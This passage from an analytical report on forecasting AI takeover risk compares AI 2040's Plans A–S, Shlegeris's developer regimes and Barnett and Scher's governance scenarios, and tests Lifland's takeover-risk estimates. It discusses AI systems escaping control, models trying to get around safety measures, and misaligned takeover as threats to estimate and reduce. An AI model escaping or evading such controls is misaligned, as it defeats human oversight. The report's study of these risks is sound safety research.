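0.5 + 0.5 × √(25/5) ≈ 1.6

times as fast. Five times the computing power for safety produces about 60% more knowledge per month.

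Developers may then use the extra safety to go faster. When Gan requires all three laboratories to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, they raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. In a separate calculation where each month of safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the laboratories kept their original pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports that under some conditions this reaction can cancel or reverse the benefit of safer technology.

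The laboratories in Gan's model may react more strongly than real ones would, because they can move computing power from customers to faster research without losing revenue, which real companies need. Customers may also push companies towards safety directly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay its provider more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This isn't evidence that competition among the developers of powerful AI would do the same, and the faults that businesses will pay to avoid may have little to do with takeover.

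As noted earlier, a company with a large safety team may still refuse to delay a release when a test goes badly.

### Willingness to pay and pressure of time

Combining all four variables into one scale from careless to careful would obscure why a developer does little for safety. It may not want to do more, or it may lack the means to. The safety-usefulness tradeoff model, which Redwood Research staff use, helps to separate these cases.

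The model assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for the sake of safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests several ways to define usefulness, including the developer's speed compared with how fast it would go if it ignored the danger from its own systems. If a safety measure slows all its work by 20%, for example, the developer loses two months of progress over ten months. Outsiders can improve safety by finding better techniques, so that the developer gets more safety from the same sacrifice, or by increasing the safety budget, the amount of usefulness the developer gives up.

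Two different developers can have the same small budget. Redwood Research describes one that fully shares the concerns of people worried about AI risk but thinks it would be disastrous to let a close competitor catch up. The other gives those concerns a much lower priority and makes concessions only because employees or others press for them.

An invented example shows why the difference matters for a forecast. Developer A would give up twelve months for safety but has only three months of lead to spend. Developer B has twelve months but would give up only three. Each therefore does three months of safety work. Suppose that the risk is 50% without any such work, and that every three months of it halve the odds:

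| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Months it would give up | 12 | 3 |
| Months it can spare | 3 | 12 |
| Risk now | 33% | 33% |
| Risk if it can spare nine more months | 6% | 33% |
| Risk if it would give up nine more months | 33% | 6% |
| Risk if each month of safety work achieves twice as much | 20% | 20% |

A and B would get the same score on a single scale of carefulness. But an international agreement that adds nine months to the lead would help only A, and strong new evidence of danger might help only B. Better techniques would help both. A forecaster who wants to predict the effects of such changes therefore needs separate variables for what the developer is willing to give up and what it can spare.

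The two entries often move together, so people tend to merge them. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks his plans by political will, and the time for safety work falls with it, from ten years to 1–3 years and then to 2–9 months. This is reasonable for his top plans, because governments that care enough can create more time. But the ranking is less suited to describing a reluctant company with a long lead or a worried one with no lead. How much a developer can spare may also affect how much it is willing to give up. Redwood Research notes that if extra capability brings diminishing returns, a reasonable developer that becomes more powerful will spend more of its advantage on safety.

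The model works less well when outsiders with different beliefs or priorities push a company to act. It assumes that the developer picks the measures that reduce the risk most for a given amount of effort. A company that wants to satisfy a regulator, the public or poorly informed employees will instead pick the measures that satisfy them with the least effort. It might give up three months on tests that look reassuring but reduce the risk very little. Redwood Research thinks these cases are plausibly more important than those the model fits, and suggests judging proposed measures partly by whether outsiders can verify them and whether a half-hearted company could still carry them out properly. In a scenario where safety effort comes mainly from outside pressure, the forecaster should therefore specify which measures the company takes, because the months it gives up are a poor measure of the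 risk.

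## Writing a set of scenarios and checking what it leaves out

If each of the four variables had just three values, such as low, medium and high, they would combine into 81 futures. Nobody can think carefully about that many, so forecasters usually write a handful of scenarios and put everything else into a residual one. People tend to give that residual scenario too little weight.

### Combining values or telling a story

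A forecaster can build a set of scenarios by picking the two or three variables that seem to matter most, listing every combination of their values and crossing out those that make no sense. For example, she might ask whether the US and China have an agreement to slow down that each can check, and whether the US government makes its own companies slow down. The answers combine into four futures. She can cross out an agreement without domestic limits, because the US couldn't keep its side while its companies raced. The other three don't overlap, and together they cover every remaining possibility. But they lack detail. "An agreement" could mean ten years of inspections or a treaty that collapses within months.

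*AI 2040* uses a version of this method. It includes a flowchart of the policy choices facing a US president in 2029, starting with whether to race China or make a deal. A president who races can also decide whether to slow down a little for safety, and whether to slow China down by force. A president who makes a deal chooses between halting frontier development and continuing it cautiously. The branches end in five plans.

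The other way is to write one future in detail, date by date, and look for the point where it stops being believable. *AI 2040* calls this scenario scrutiny. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that many proposals run into difficulties when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. Finding those difficulties can improve the proposal.

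In Plan C, the leading US company pauses to work on safety. A grid would record this as a single value, "the leader pauses", but an author writing it as a story has to explain what would keep the pause going once rivals had caught up. In the story, the president first seeks a deal with China, but China insists on checking US compliance and the US won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company then reluctantly pauses. Its competitors catch up, China closes in, and the pause ends after the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China.

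A story can also show how large a danger could become over time, such as the faster race that would follow a failed deal between the US and China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that ten times the computing power might make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times might make it ten times as fast. If the step from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year when the deal began, it would take about five weeks after a hundredfold increase. In the story, China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada and the US builds its in Mongolia, where the rival could easily destroy them.

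However, a story tests only the path its author chose. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US makes only good choices in the Plan A story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. A coherent story of this kind shows that a capable government could make the plan work, but it isn't evidence that a real government would. The two methods are therefore best used together. A grid can turn up futures that nobody thought to write about, and a story can show that one cell of the grid should be split in two, for example into a pause that lasts and one that doesn't.

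### Three sets of scenarios

The six plans in *AI 2040*'s comparison are ways the US could respond to advanced AI from early 2029. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, wrote the comparison. These definitions follow Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements.

- **Plan A, verified slowdown:** The US and China make a deal that each can verify. Almost all AI research becomes public, and countries slow down whenever they need to for safety.
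- **Plan B, sabotage of China:** The US attacks China's AI programme to lengthen its own lead, and spends the lead on safety. One variant includes physical attacks, while another is limited to cyberattacks and disruption of supply chains.
- **Plan C+, domestic regulation:** The US government slows its own companies by at least two months without sabotaging China.
- **Plan C, burning the lead:** The leading company slows down by at least a month, without domestic regulation.
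- **Plan D, race:** Companies go at nearly maximum speed but devote at least 1% of their resources to safety. Anything below 1% counts as "Plan E".
- **Plan S, indefinite halt:** Progress at the frontier stops for at least a few years. In the story, existing models keep running, but governments ban research into better algorithms.

Plan C assumes that the leading company is responsible and has a lead of one to twelve months. The summary of the project's alignment roadmap includes both assumptions, but the short definition of Plan C leaves them out. A company with a one-month lead would have to spend all of it to meet the definition, while a company with a twelve-month lead could spend one month and keep most of its lead. A careful estimate would treat these as separate cases.

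(The plan labels are older than *AI 2040*, and "Plan A" in another source may refer to a different plan.)

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, starts from the developer instead of the government. He describes several regimes that differ in how much a developer can and will do about misalignment. In the strictest, the developer makes a "safety case", an argument that its system is acceptably safe. Shlegeris takes this to mean a less than 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% if a model tries hard to get around the safety measures. A rushed reasonable developer would like to be careful but is in too much of a hurry. A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Shlegeris also mentions a developer in an existential war, which is indifferent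 between an AI takeover and an enemy victory.

Shlegeris describes one version of the unreasonable developer in which about ten people at the company are seriously worried about misalignment, while the company itself expresses concern about AI risk but doesn't take it seriously. These employees can introduce safety measures only as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures must therefore use few resources and hardly disturb anyone else's work. He sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's computing power.

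Several commenters thought this was too generous. One reasoned that ten people out of perhaps a thousand researchers would get about 1%, but had persuaded Shlegeris to use a higher number because some requests, such as monitoring how staff use AI systems, would look reasonable to the company for other reasons. A commenter with experience at Google also started from 1% but lowered the figure to perhaps 0.3%, because safety teams need less computing power than teams that build more capable models and the company would value their work less. Another noted that OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, spread over four years, and then withdrew the promise. This commenter suspected that 3% of a company's current computing power would be more than OpenAI had promised.

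The critics also doubted that ten people could do much without making somebody's work harder. The commenter with Google experience thought almost no useful measures would avoid this, though he later conceded that the team might check records of the company's AI use after the fact. He also thought useful work was possible with 0.3% of computing power, so the share was not his main objection, but it does affect how a forecaster classifies the company. If the ten people do all its safety work, a share of 1% or 3% might place it in Plan D, while 0.3% would place it in Plan E.

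*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) organises about 400 research questions under four scenarios that start from what governments do. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier AI development. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development globally. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. In "Threat of Sabotage", great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to attack any rival project that goes too far.

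The table compares all three sets using the four variables from the previous section. "Open" means that the scenario's definition leaves the variable unspecified.

| Scenario | Lead time | International coordination | Government involvement | Safety staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***AI 2040*** | | | | |
| A: verified slowdown | Matters less, since rivals slow down too | Verified US–China deal that other countries join | Each state regulates its own companies | About a million researcher-years in Lifland's comparison |
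| B: sabotage of China | Longer because of attacks on China | None with China | Sabotage abroad; in the story, one US project under the president | Gains from the longer lead; amount open |
| C+: domestic regulation | At least two months of slowdown | No deal with China | Rules that slow US companies | Open |
| C: burning the lead | 1–12 months, with at least one month spent | No deal with China | No domestic regulation | A responsible leader chooses |
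| D: race | Hardly any spent | No deal with China | Light regulation | At least 1% of resources; about 200 researcher-years |
| S: indefinite halt | Matters little while the halt holds | Global moratorium | Bans on frontier development | Open |
| **Shlegeris** | | | | |
| Safety case | Open, but enough to be cautious | Open | Open | Enough to meet the 1% and 5% limits |
| Rushed reasonable developer | Short | Open | Open | Willing but short of time |
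| Rushed unreasonable developer | Open | Open | Open | About ten concerned staff and perhaps 3% of computing power |
| **Barnett and Scher** | | | | |
| Off Switch and Halt | Matters little while the halt holds | Global limits that states enforce | States build and use the means to stop AI | Open |
| US National Project | The US tries to keep its lead | The US seeks control, not agreement | State-led development | Open |
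| Light-Touch | Open | Little | Minimal | Companies choose |
| Threat of Sabotage | States attack a rival that gets too far ahead | Mutual threats | States watch and sabotage one another's projects | Open |

Shlegeris leaves most of the political columns open, while Barnett and Scher say little about safety staff. Their scenarios can therefore describe the same future at different levels. A rushed unreasonable developer could easily exist in a Light-Touch world, for example. A forecaster shouldn't put both in one list and add up their weights, but she can place one set inside the other. Suppose she thinks that the leading developer in a Light-Touch world has a 60% chance of being reasonable, with a 25% risk of takeover, and a 40% chance of being unreasonable, with a 50% risk. Her estimate for Light-Touch is then

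0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, or 35%.

The gap between companies, one of the open columns, changes Shlegeris's advice even when the ten people have the same resources. If the unreasonable company is the clear leader, he suggests that responsible companies behind it should do safety research that the leader can adopt. If it is one of several equals, he suggests that its concerned staff should concentrate on preventing their own company from causing a catastrophe.

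### Does every future fit exactly one scenario?

A simple test for overlap is to describe a possible future in a paragraph and ask several people which scenario it belongs to. Suppose the US makes its companies slow down by three months and imposes very strict controls on chip exports to China. People could reasonably assign this future to either Plan B or Plan C+. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that strict export controls would be a moderate version of Plan B, but Hamamoto's summary of Lifland's comparison puts export controls in Plan C+.

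This kind of overlap distorts the total by counting some futures twice. If a forecaster gives Plans B and C+ 15% each, but 5 points of each cover the same futures, the combined probability of the two plans is 25%, not 30%. She could fix this with a rule that only cyberattacks, physical attacks and covert interference count as Plan B.

The forecaster also needs a rule for classifying futures in which policy changes over time. Barnett and Scher doubt that Light-Touch can last and include a diagram of how one scenario could lead to another. In the stories that *AI 2040* tells for Plans B, C and D, the US also tries to negotiate, but the talks fail because the US won't let China verify its compliance. The same future could therefore look like an attempted Plan A on one date and an actual Plan C on another. The forecaster can classify each future by the policy in force on a particular date, such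 as the day AI systems first automate coding, or write scenarios for whole sequences of policies.

To find gaps, she can look for futures just outside each definition. Suppose regulation slows US companies by only one month. This is too short for Plan C+, and Plan C excludes domestic regulation. Plan D might cover it if "nearly maximum speed" allows for a month's delay. A two-year halt under an agreement between the US and China might also fit none of the plans, because Plan S requires "at least a few years" and Plan A requires public research. She can easily close such gaps by changing the thresholds.

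A set of scenarios can leave out whole strategies. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the US could slow down on its own and hope that China follows, and that the flowchart has no branch for this. He also told 80,000 Hours that there were too many possible deals to fit into it. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a "Plan A*" that would tightly restrict the supply of chips without trying to stop the discovery of better algorithms. The commenter thought that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many futures. A reply described it as one of roughly five plans that could compete with the published Plan A.

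Comparing sets written by different people can reveal what each author left out. Threat of Sabotage has no close equivalent among *AI 2040*'s plans, because Plan B is about the US getting ahead, not about rivals holding each other back. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter" (a long slump in progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion. None of the three sets in the table has a row for an AI winter. *AI 2040*'s plans all describe American choices, so they don't include a future in which a Chinese company leads. A forecaster may judge these futures unlikely, but the set still has to cover them, if only in the residual scenario.

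The last test is whether someone could later tell which scenario had happened. Plan A does fairly well on this. In its first year, companies that have bought more than 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, worth about $100 million, declare what they own. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Outsiders could check whether such declarations and inspections took place.

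Plans C and D are harder to tell apart, because an observer can't say that a company slowed down by a month without knowing how fast it would otherwise have gone. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that the plans lump together deliberate limits on speed and safety rules that happen to slow companies down. A better definition would name something a company visibly does, such as stopping all training of more capable models for 30 days. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for US regulation include conditions of this sort. One would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to transparent safety work. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

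Shlegeris's regimes have a similar problem, because nobody can observe "reasonable" directly. The forecaster would have to replace it with observable signs like those in the earlier baseline, such as release delays.

### How easily people overlook missing possibilities

These tests are worthwhile because people rarely notice on their own what a list omits. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) demonstrated this using a diagram that broke down the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car not starting. Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many would come from each cause on the list, including a final category for "all other problems".

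One group saw the full tree, which had six named causes. Two other groups saw trees with three of those causes missing. If these groups had noticed the omission, they would have moved the weight of the missing causes into "all other problems".

| | Full tree | Starting system, ignition and vandalism missing | Battery, fuel system and other engine problems missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight that people gave to "all other problems" | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
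| Weight it should have had, judging by the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the middle column, people who saw the full tree assigned 39 percentage points to the causes missing from the shorter one. People who saw the shorter tree assigned only about 6 points more to "all other problems" and spread the rest among the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

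Hirt and Castellan (1988) later suggested that people may have stretched the remaining categories to include the missing causes, which would partly excuse their answers. A person who doesn't see "ignition" on the list might count an ignition fault as a battery problem. Similarly, someone who expects the state to take over AI companies might put that future under "domestic regulation" if no scenario describes it. The total would then include the weight they give to a state takeover, but combine it with the risk estimate for domestic regulation.

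The 1978 study also found that people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches. This is a reason to be cautious about splitting C from C+, or Plan B into physical and cyber variants, even where the split makes the risk estimates clearer. The forecaster can check for this effect by asking one group about the combined scenario and another about its parts.

Mechanics know most of the ways a car can fail, but a forecaster working on AI has no complete list to measure her residual against. She can at least name five or six scenarios she left out before giving the residual a weight, and ask someone who disagrees with her to add more.

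### Criticisms of the sets

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario's most important gap was a state takeover of the AI companies. In the story, both presidential candidates in 2028 try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, so the reader asked why neither would propose taking over the companies. The reader cited the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations as a legal basis, and Prohibition as evidence that the country is capable of drastic measures. The reader also doubted that private ownership could survive a deal with China, because a government that considered superintelligence dangerous enough to need a deal would be unlikely to leave it to private companies.

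Plan B does include a government takeover, in which the US merges the staff, chips and algorithms of its major companies into one project under the president. But Plan B also involves attacking China's programme, so it doesn't cover a takeover that accompanies a peaceful deal or one in which the US leaves China alone. Barnett and Scher's US National Project comes closer to treating state control separately, though it too assumes a race for global dominance. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that if every leading company is in one country, a government could nationalise them and put one man in control of all the AI systems. This may explain why his team doesn't recommend a takeover, but a set of scenarios meant for estimating risk has to include bad futures as well as good ones. The simplest fix is to record who owns the leading project as a separate feature of each scenario.

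Another criticism is that a single ranking hides several dimensions. Kokotajlo says the flowchart orders its options roughly by speed, from Plan D, the fastest, to Plan S, the slowest. Plan B is slower than Plan C and gives the leader more time for safety work, but it also brings a higher risk of war, so the order by speed is not also an order of safety, though a reader could easily take it for one. The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B, partly because a government might carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

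Barnett and Scher avoid this problem by rating each scenario separately for four dangers. They rate the risk of loss of control as high in both the US National Project and Light-Touch. The risk of misuse by terrorists and others is low in the National Project, because the state restricts access to powerful AI, and high in Light-Touch. The risk of war is high in the National Project and middling in Light-Touch. A single ranking couldn't show both differences. *AI 2040* arranges its options by speed, which is sensible for a flowchart, and Lifland's comparison rates the plans separately on the chance of avoiding takeover and the chance of a great future. But those two ratings don't show how much of the danger comes from war and how much from dictatorship.

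The people who wrote these sets also grade the option they recommend. The AI Futures Project rates Plan A above Plans B, C and D, and Barnett and Scher give the halt, which they favour, the lowest risk ratings. The recommended plan usually gets more attention too. In the LessWrong discussion, one of *AI 2040*'s writers said that he went into less detail in the stories for the other plans and gave them no definite ending. An author who spends months on one plan will fix many of its weaknesses and leave those in the other plans.

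There are several replies. Lifland's estimates are medians across better and worse ways of carrying out each plan, so the comparison doesn't assume that Plan A goes as well as it does in the story. The authors also say that Plan S might be better than Plan A, and in their success story Plan A works only just in time. They prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown under Plan S to collapse within a decade or so into another race, with less alignment research done in the meantime. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario is meant partly as a minimum standard for judging what politicians propose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers some of the plan's critics by telling them to work out an alternative.

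These replies are better evidence that the authors are candid than that their comparison is reliable. Authors can be frank about a plan's faults and still see its strengths more clearly than those of its rivals. It would help if supporters of Plan S or a national project wrote their own scenarios at similar length, and people with no favourite then estimated the risk in each. Until then, there is little reason to trust small differences in estimated risk between Plan A and its closest competitors. The large gap between Plan A and an outright race is harder to explain by favouritism alone, since a plan that allows years of safety work has an obvious advantage over one that allows months.

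Finally, vivid detail can make a future seem more probable than it is. Every added detail is one more thing that has to come true, so a longer story can't be more likely than a shorter one it contains. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) found that even professional forecasters could get this wrong. One group put the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations at 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the two events together seem more likely than the break alone.

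*AI 2040* gives its own Plan A low odds of happening. Detail also lets critics find specific mistakes. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, attacked the story's claim that the economy would grow by about 50% in one year. That kind of error can make the whole story seem less likely, even though the case for slowing down doesn't depend on the growth figure. The 1978 fault-tree study found that adding detail to the branches had only small effects on people's judgments.

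The danger is greatest when a forecaster estimates the chances of two futures after reading a long story about one and a single line about the other. She can reduce it by writing every scenario both as a story, which helps her think through what would happen, and as a short definition, which states only the conditions that must hold. Her estimates should refer to the definition. The definition of Plan A, for example, would require a verified deal and public research, but not data centres in Mongolia.

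## Estimating the risk in each scenario and testing the numbers

In *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement to *AI 2040*, Eli Lifland estimated how likely humanity is to avoid a misaligned takeover under each plan except Plan S. According to Hamamoto, Lifland assumed that the US attempts each plan from early 2029, considered better and worse ways of carrying it out, and reported his median. Lifland also estimated the chance of a great future.

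| Plan | Takeoff length | Chance of avoiding takeover | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 28% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 55% | 25% |
| C: burning the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 60% | 20% |
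| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 75% | 10% |

Lifland also compared how much safety work developers could do under the worst of these plans, Plan D, and the best, Plan A. Plan D allows 200 researcher-years and 500,000 H100-equivalent-years of computing (one unit is one Nvidia H100 chip, or its equivalent, running for a year). Plan A allows a million researcher-years and 100 billion H100-equivalent-years.

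Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, which he calls rough best guesses. He is confident only that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. This is sensible because Plans B, C+ and C are five points apart, so a small error could change their order, whereas Plan A leads Plan B by 22 points and Plan D by 47.

The last column also reflects how well things go once takeover is avoided. If a great future requires avoiding takeover, then 58% of the takeover-free futures under Plan A are great (42 out of 72), compared with 40% under Plan D. If Plan A improved only the chance of avoiding takeover and left that 40% unchanged, the chance of a great future would rise from 10% to 29% (0.72 × 0.40). The other 13 points of Plan A's 42% come from better outcomes after takeover is avoided, for example because nobody becomes a dictator. Plan B does five points better than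 Plan C+ on takeover but has the same chance of a great future, which fits the authors' worry that sabotage could lead to war and concentrate power.

### How much depends on the forecaster

Five of *AI 2040*'s six authors also gave their own estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover. Hamamoto reports that these range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D, but only from 70% to 81% under Plan A. They rest on looser assumptions than Lifland's table, so the two can be compared only approximately.

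The authors' Plan D estimates therefore differ by up to 45 points, almost as much as Lifland's estimate changes between Plan D and Plan A. Their Plan A estimates differ by at most 11 points. When the estimates are converted to odds, the most optimistic author's odds are 11 times the most pessimistic author's under Plan D, but less than twice as high under Plan A.

The ranges also limit how much each author can think Plan A would reduce the risk. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 10% under Plan D to between 70% and 81% under Plan A, a gain of 60 to 71 points. Greenblatt's rises from 55% to somewhere in the same range, a gain of 15 to 26 points. They nearly agree about the risk that would remain under Plan A, but their estimates of how much risk it would remove differ by at least 34 points.

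A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that alignment is either easy enough for hurried developers, hard enough to require Plan A, or too hard even for that:

| | Hurried developers succeed | Only Plan A succeeds | Even Plan A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 10% | 60–71% | 19–30% |
| Greenblatt | 55% | 15–26% | 19–30% |

On this reading, the two mainly disagree about whether developers could solve alignment while racing. New evidence on that question could change their Plan D estimates a great deal while barely affecting their Plan A estimates.

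The ranking of the two plans doesn't depend on which author is right, since the lowest estimate for Plan A (70%) is above the highest for Plan D (55%). But all five worked on the plan together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that Plan A would work as written. Soares expects that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He mainly hopes the plan would produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

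A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement was more pessimistic still, giving a 98% chance of extinction or loss of human control if AI research continues in anything like its present form. The commenter also thought that closer public scrutiny of the laboratories would do little to help. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* leans towards alignment being modestly easier than the authors think. The 11-point range under Plan A therefore understates how much informed people disagree.

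Even the authors' own estimates vary with the question. The lowest of the five authors' estimates of takeover risk under Plan A is 19%. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a lower figure of 15%, but for "total catastrophe", and Greenblatt's earlier estimate of 7% was for a different Plan A.

### Two sets of figures for Plan C

In the main text of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put the risk of takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. Lifland's table lists the same risk as 60%, ten percentage points above his figure in the main text.

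The definition of Plan C could explain part of the difference. In the main text, the president promises strong regulation, which brings the story closer to Plan C+. But Lifland's risk for Plan C+ is still 55%, so this explains at most half of the gap. The two estimates may also assume different things about how the plan goes. In the story, the leading company pauses, but an estimate that assumes only an attempt at Plan C also has to cover versions in which the company does less. Finally, the authors may have made the estimates at different times, since they were still revising the supplements in late September 2026.

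The gap might also reflect the difference between a median and a mean. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan C could go in three equally likely ways, with a 20%, 40% or 90% chance of avoiding takeover. The median is 40%, as in Lifland's table, and the mean is 50%, as in his main-text estimate. Both of his figures could therefore be consistent with the same beliefs.

Combining the table with scenario weights requires the mean, because under the law of total probability a plan's overall risk is the average over all the ways it could go. In this example, using the median would overstate the risk by ten points.

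Mixing the two sets of figures can produce strange results. Greenblatt estimates a takeover risk of about 20% for Plan C in the main text, and his estimate for Plan A in the supplement must be at least 19%. Together, these imply that Plan A lowers the risk by at most about one percentage point compared with Plan C. Yet Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, calls Plan A at least the best plan anyone has written up. He might prefer it for reasons unrelated to takeover, but the two estimates more likely rest on different assumptions. A forecaster comparing plans should use figures from a single exercise.

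### What the estimates imply about researchers and chips

Lifland's figures can also be used to estimate the value of extra safety work. Moving from Plan D to Plan A multiplies the odds of avoiding takeover by 7.7, from 0.33 (0.25/0.75) to 2.57 (0.72/0.28).

Researcher-years rise 5,000-fold between the two plans, which is 3.7 successive tenfold increases. If extra researchers caused the whole improvement, and each tenfold increase multiplied the odds by the same amount, that amount would be

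7.7^(1/3.7) ≈ 1.7.

The same calculation can be done for computing power and for takeoff length:

| What changes | Increase from D to A | Effect on the odds if it explained everything |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 5,000-fold | × 1.7 for each tenfold increase |
| Safety computing | 200,000-fold | × 1.5 for each tenfold increase |
| Takeoff length | 6-fold | × 2.2 for each doubling |

These are three competing explanations of one improvement, so a forecaster can't apply all three at once. Even with takeoff length set aside, many combinations would fit. If each tenfold increase in researcher-years multiplied the odds by r, and each tenfold increase in computing multiplied them by c, then

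r^3.7 × c^5.3 ≈ 7.7.

The work could depend entirely on researchers (r = 1.7, c = 1), entirely on computing (r = 1, c = 1.5), or about equally on both (r ≈ 1.3, c ≈ 1.2). Plan A also requires developers to publish their research, which may make each researcher more productive.

To separate these effects, Lifland would need to estimate the risk in a scenario where one input grows without the others. Plan S might be such a scenario, because it could give researchers many years to work with existing models while the supply of computing power grew little.

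Large errors in the inputs need not change the result much. A million researcher-years over six years means nearly 170,000 people working full time, which may be optimistic. If Plan A produced a tenth as much research, the chance of avoiding takeover would fall from 72% to 60%, even if researchers were responsible for the entire improvement. If computing power were responsible instead, a tenfold shortfall would reduce the chance to 64%.

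Errors in Lifland's probabilities matter more. If his estimate for Plan A were ten points too high and his estimate for Plan D ten points too low, Plan A would multiply the odds by 3.0 instead of 7.7. If both errors ran the other way, it would multiply them by 26. Each tenfold increase in researcher-years could then multiply the odds by anywhere from 1.35 to 2.4. Using another author's estimates makes an even bigger difference. The same comparison gives a factor of 21 to 38 for Kokotajlo and 1.9 to 3.5 for Greenblatt. The figure of 1.7 therefore reflects Lifland's guesses and is too uncertain to use as a general rule for how much safety research is worth.

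### The gap between Plans C and D

Extra time can't explain why Plan C does so much better than Plan D, even though it seems the obvious reason that slower plans are safer. The chance of avoiding takeover is 15 points higher under Plan C, but takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer. If time were the reason, those five weeks would have to double the odds of success. If every further five weeks did the same, the extra five years in Plan A would double the odds 50 times, which is implausible.

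A more reasonable assumption is that each doubling of takeoff length multiplies the odds by 2.2, the value that fits Plans A and D. The other plans can then serve as a test:

| Plan | Takeoff length | Chance of avoiding takeover predicted from time alone | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| C | 1.1 years | 27% | 40% |
| C+ | 1.5 years | 35% | 45% |
| B, cyberattacks only | 2 years | 42% | 50% for Plan B as a whole |
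| B, physical attacks | 3 years | 54% | 50% for Plan B as a whole |
| A | 6 years | 72% | 72% |

Lifland's estimates for C and C+ are 13 and 10 points higher than time alone would predict. One likely reason is that Plan C assumes a responsible leading company, while Plan D requires companies to spend only 1% of their resources on safety. A company that takes warnings seriously could make more progress on safety in the same amount of time.

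The five weeks may also come at an especially useful time. In *AI 2040*'s story for Plan D, AI systems make software research 25 times as fast as today by the middle of 2030, and 250 times as fast late that year. If safety research sped up by as much, five weeks at 25 times today's speed would equal about two and a half years of work at today's pace. That assumption is generous, because *AI 2040* predicts that safety teams in Plan C will be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own results, and faster research doesn't correct for optimism.

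When risk is measured in odds, moving from D to C achieves about a third of the improvement from D to A, with only a fiftieth of the extra time. The table can't show how much of that third comes from the company's character, the resources it spends on safety or the timing of its pause.

### If the agreement collapses

Plan A also needs the agreement between the US and China to last, because the handoff comes in 2040, eleven years after the first agreement. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, considers collapse the plan's biggest risk, particularly if countries move too slowly. According to Hamamoto, Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, until the last one expired in 2026, but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

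The plan could fail in several ways. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it only half of a deal, because the plan explains how countries would monitor computing power but not how they would make decisions together. Two countries could therefore comply with every inspection and still disagree about whether to allow the next training run.

The deal could also erode without anyone openly breaking it. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter imagined an Indian company publishing too little about a new training method. Academics notice that the company's model seems more capable and alert the US regulator, but by the time the US and Indian regulators make progress in their talks, companies elsewhere have probably copied the method. The commenter doubted that such regulation could slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two. Greenblatt is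 more hopeful about imperfect versions of the plan. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves, and that a badly implemented deal could improve over time.

#### The dry tinder objection

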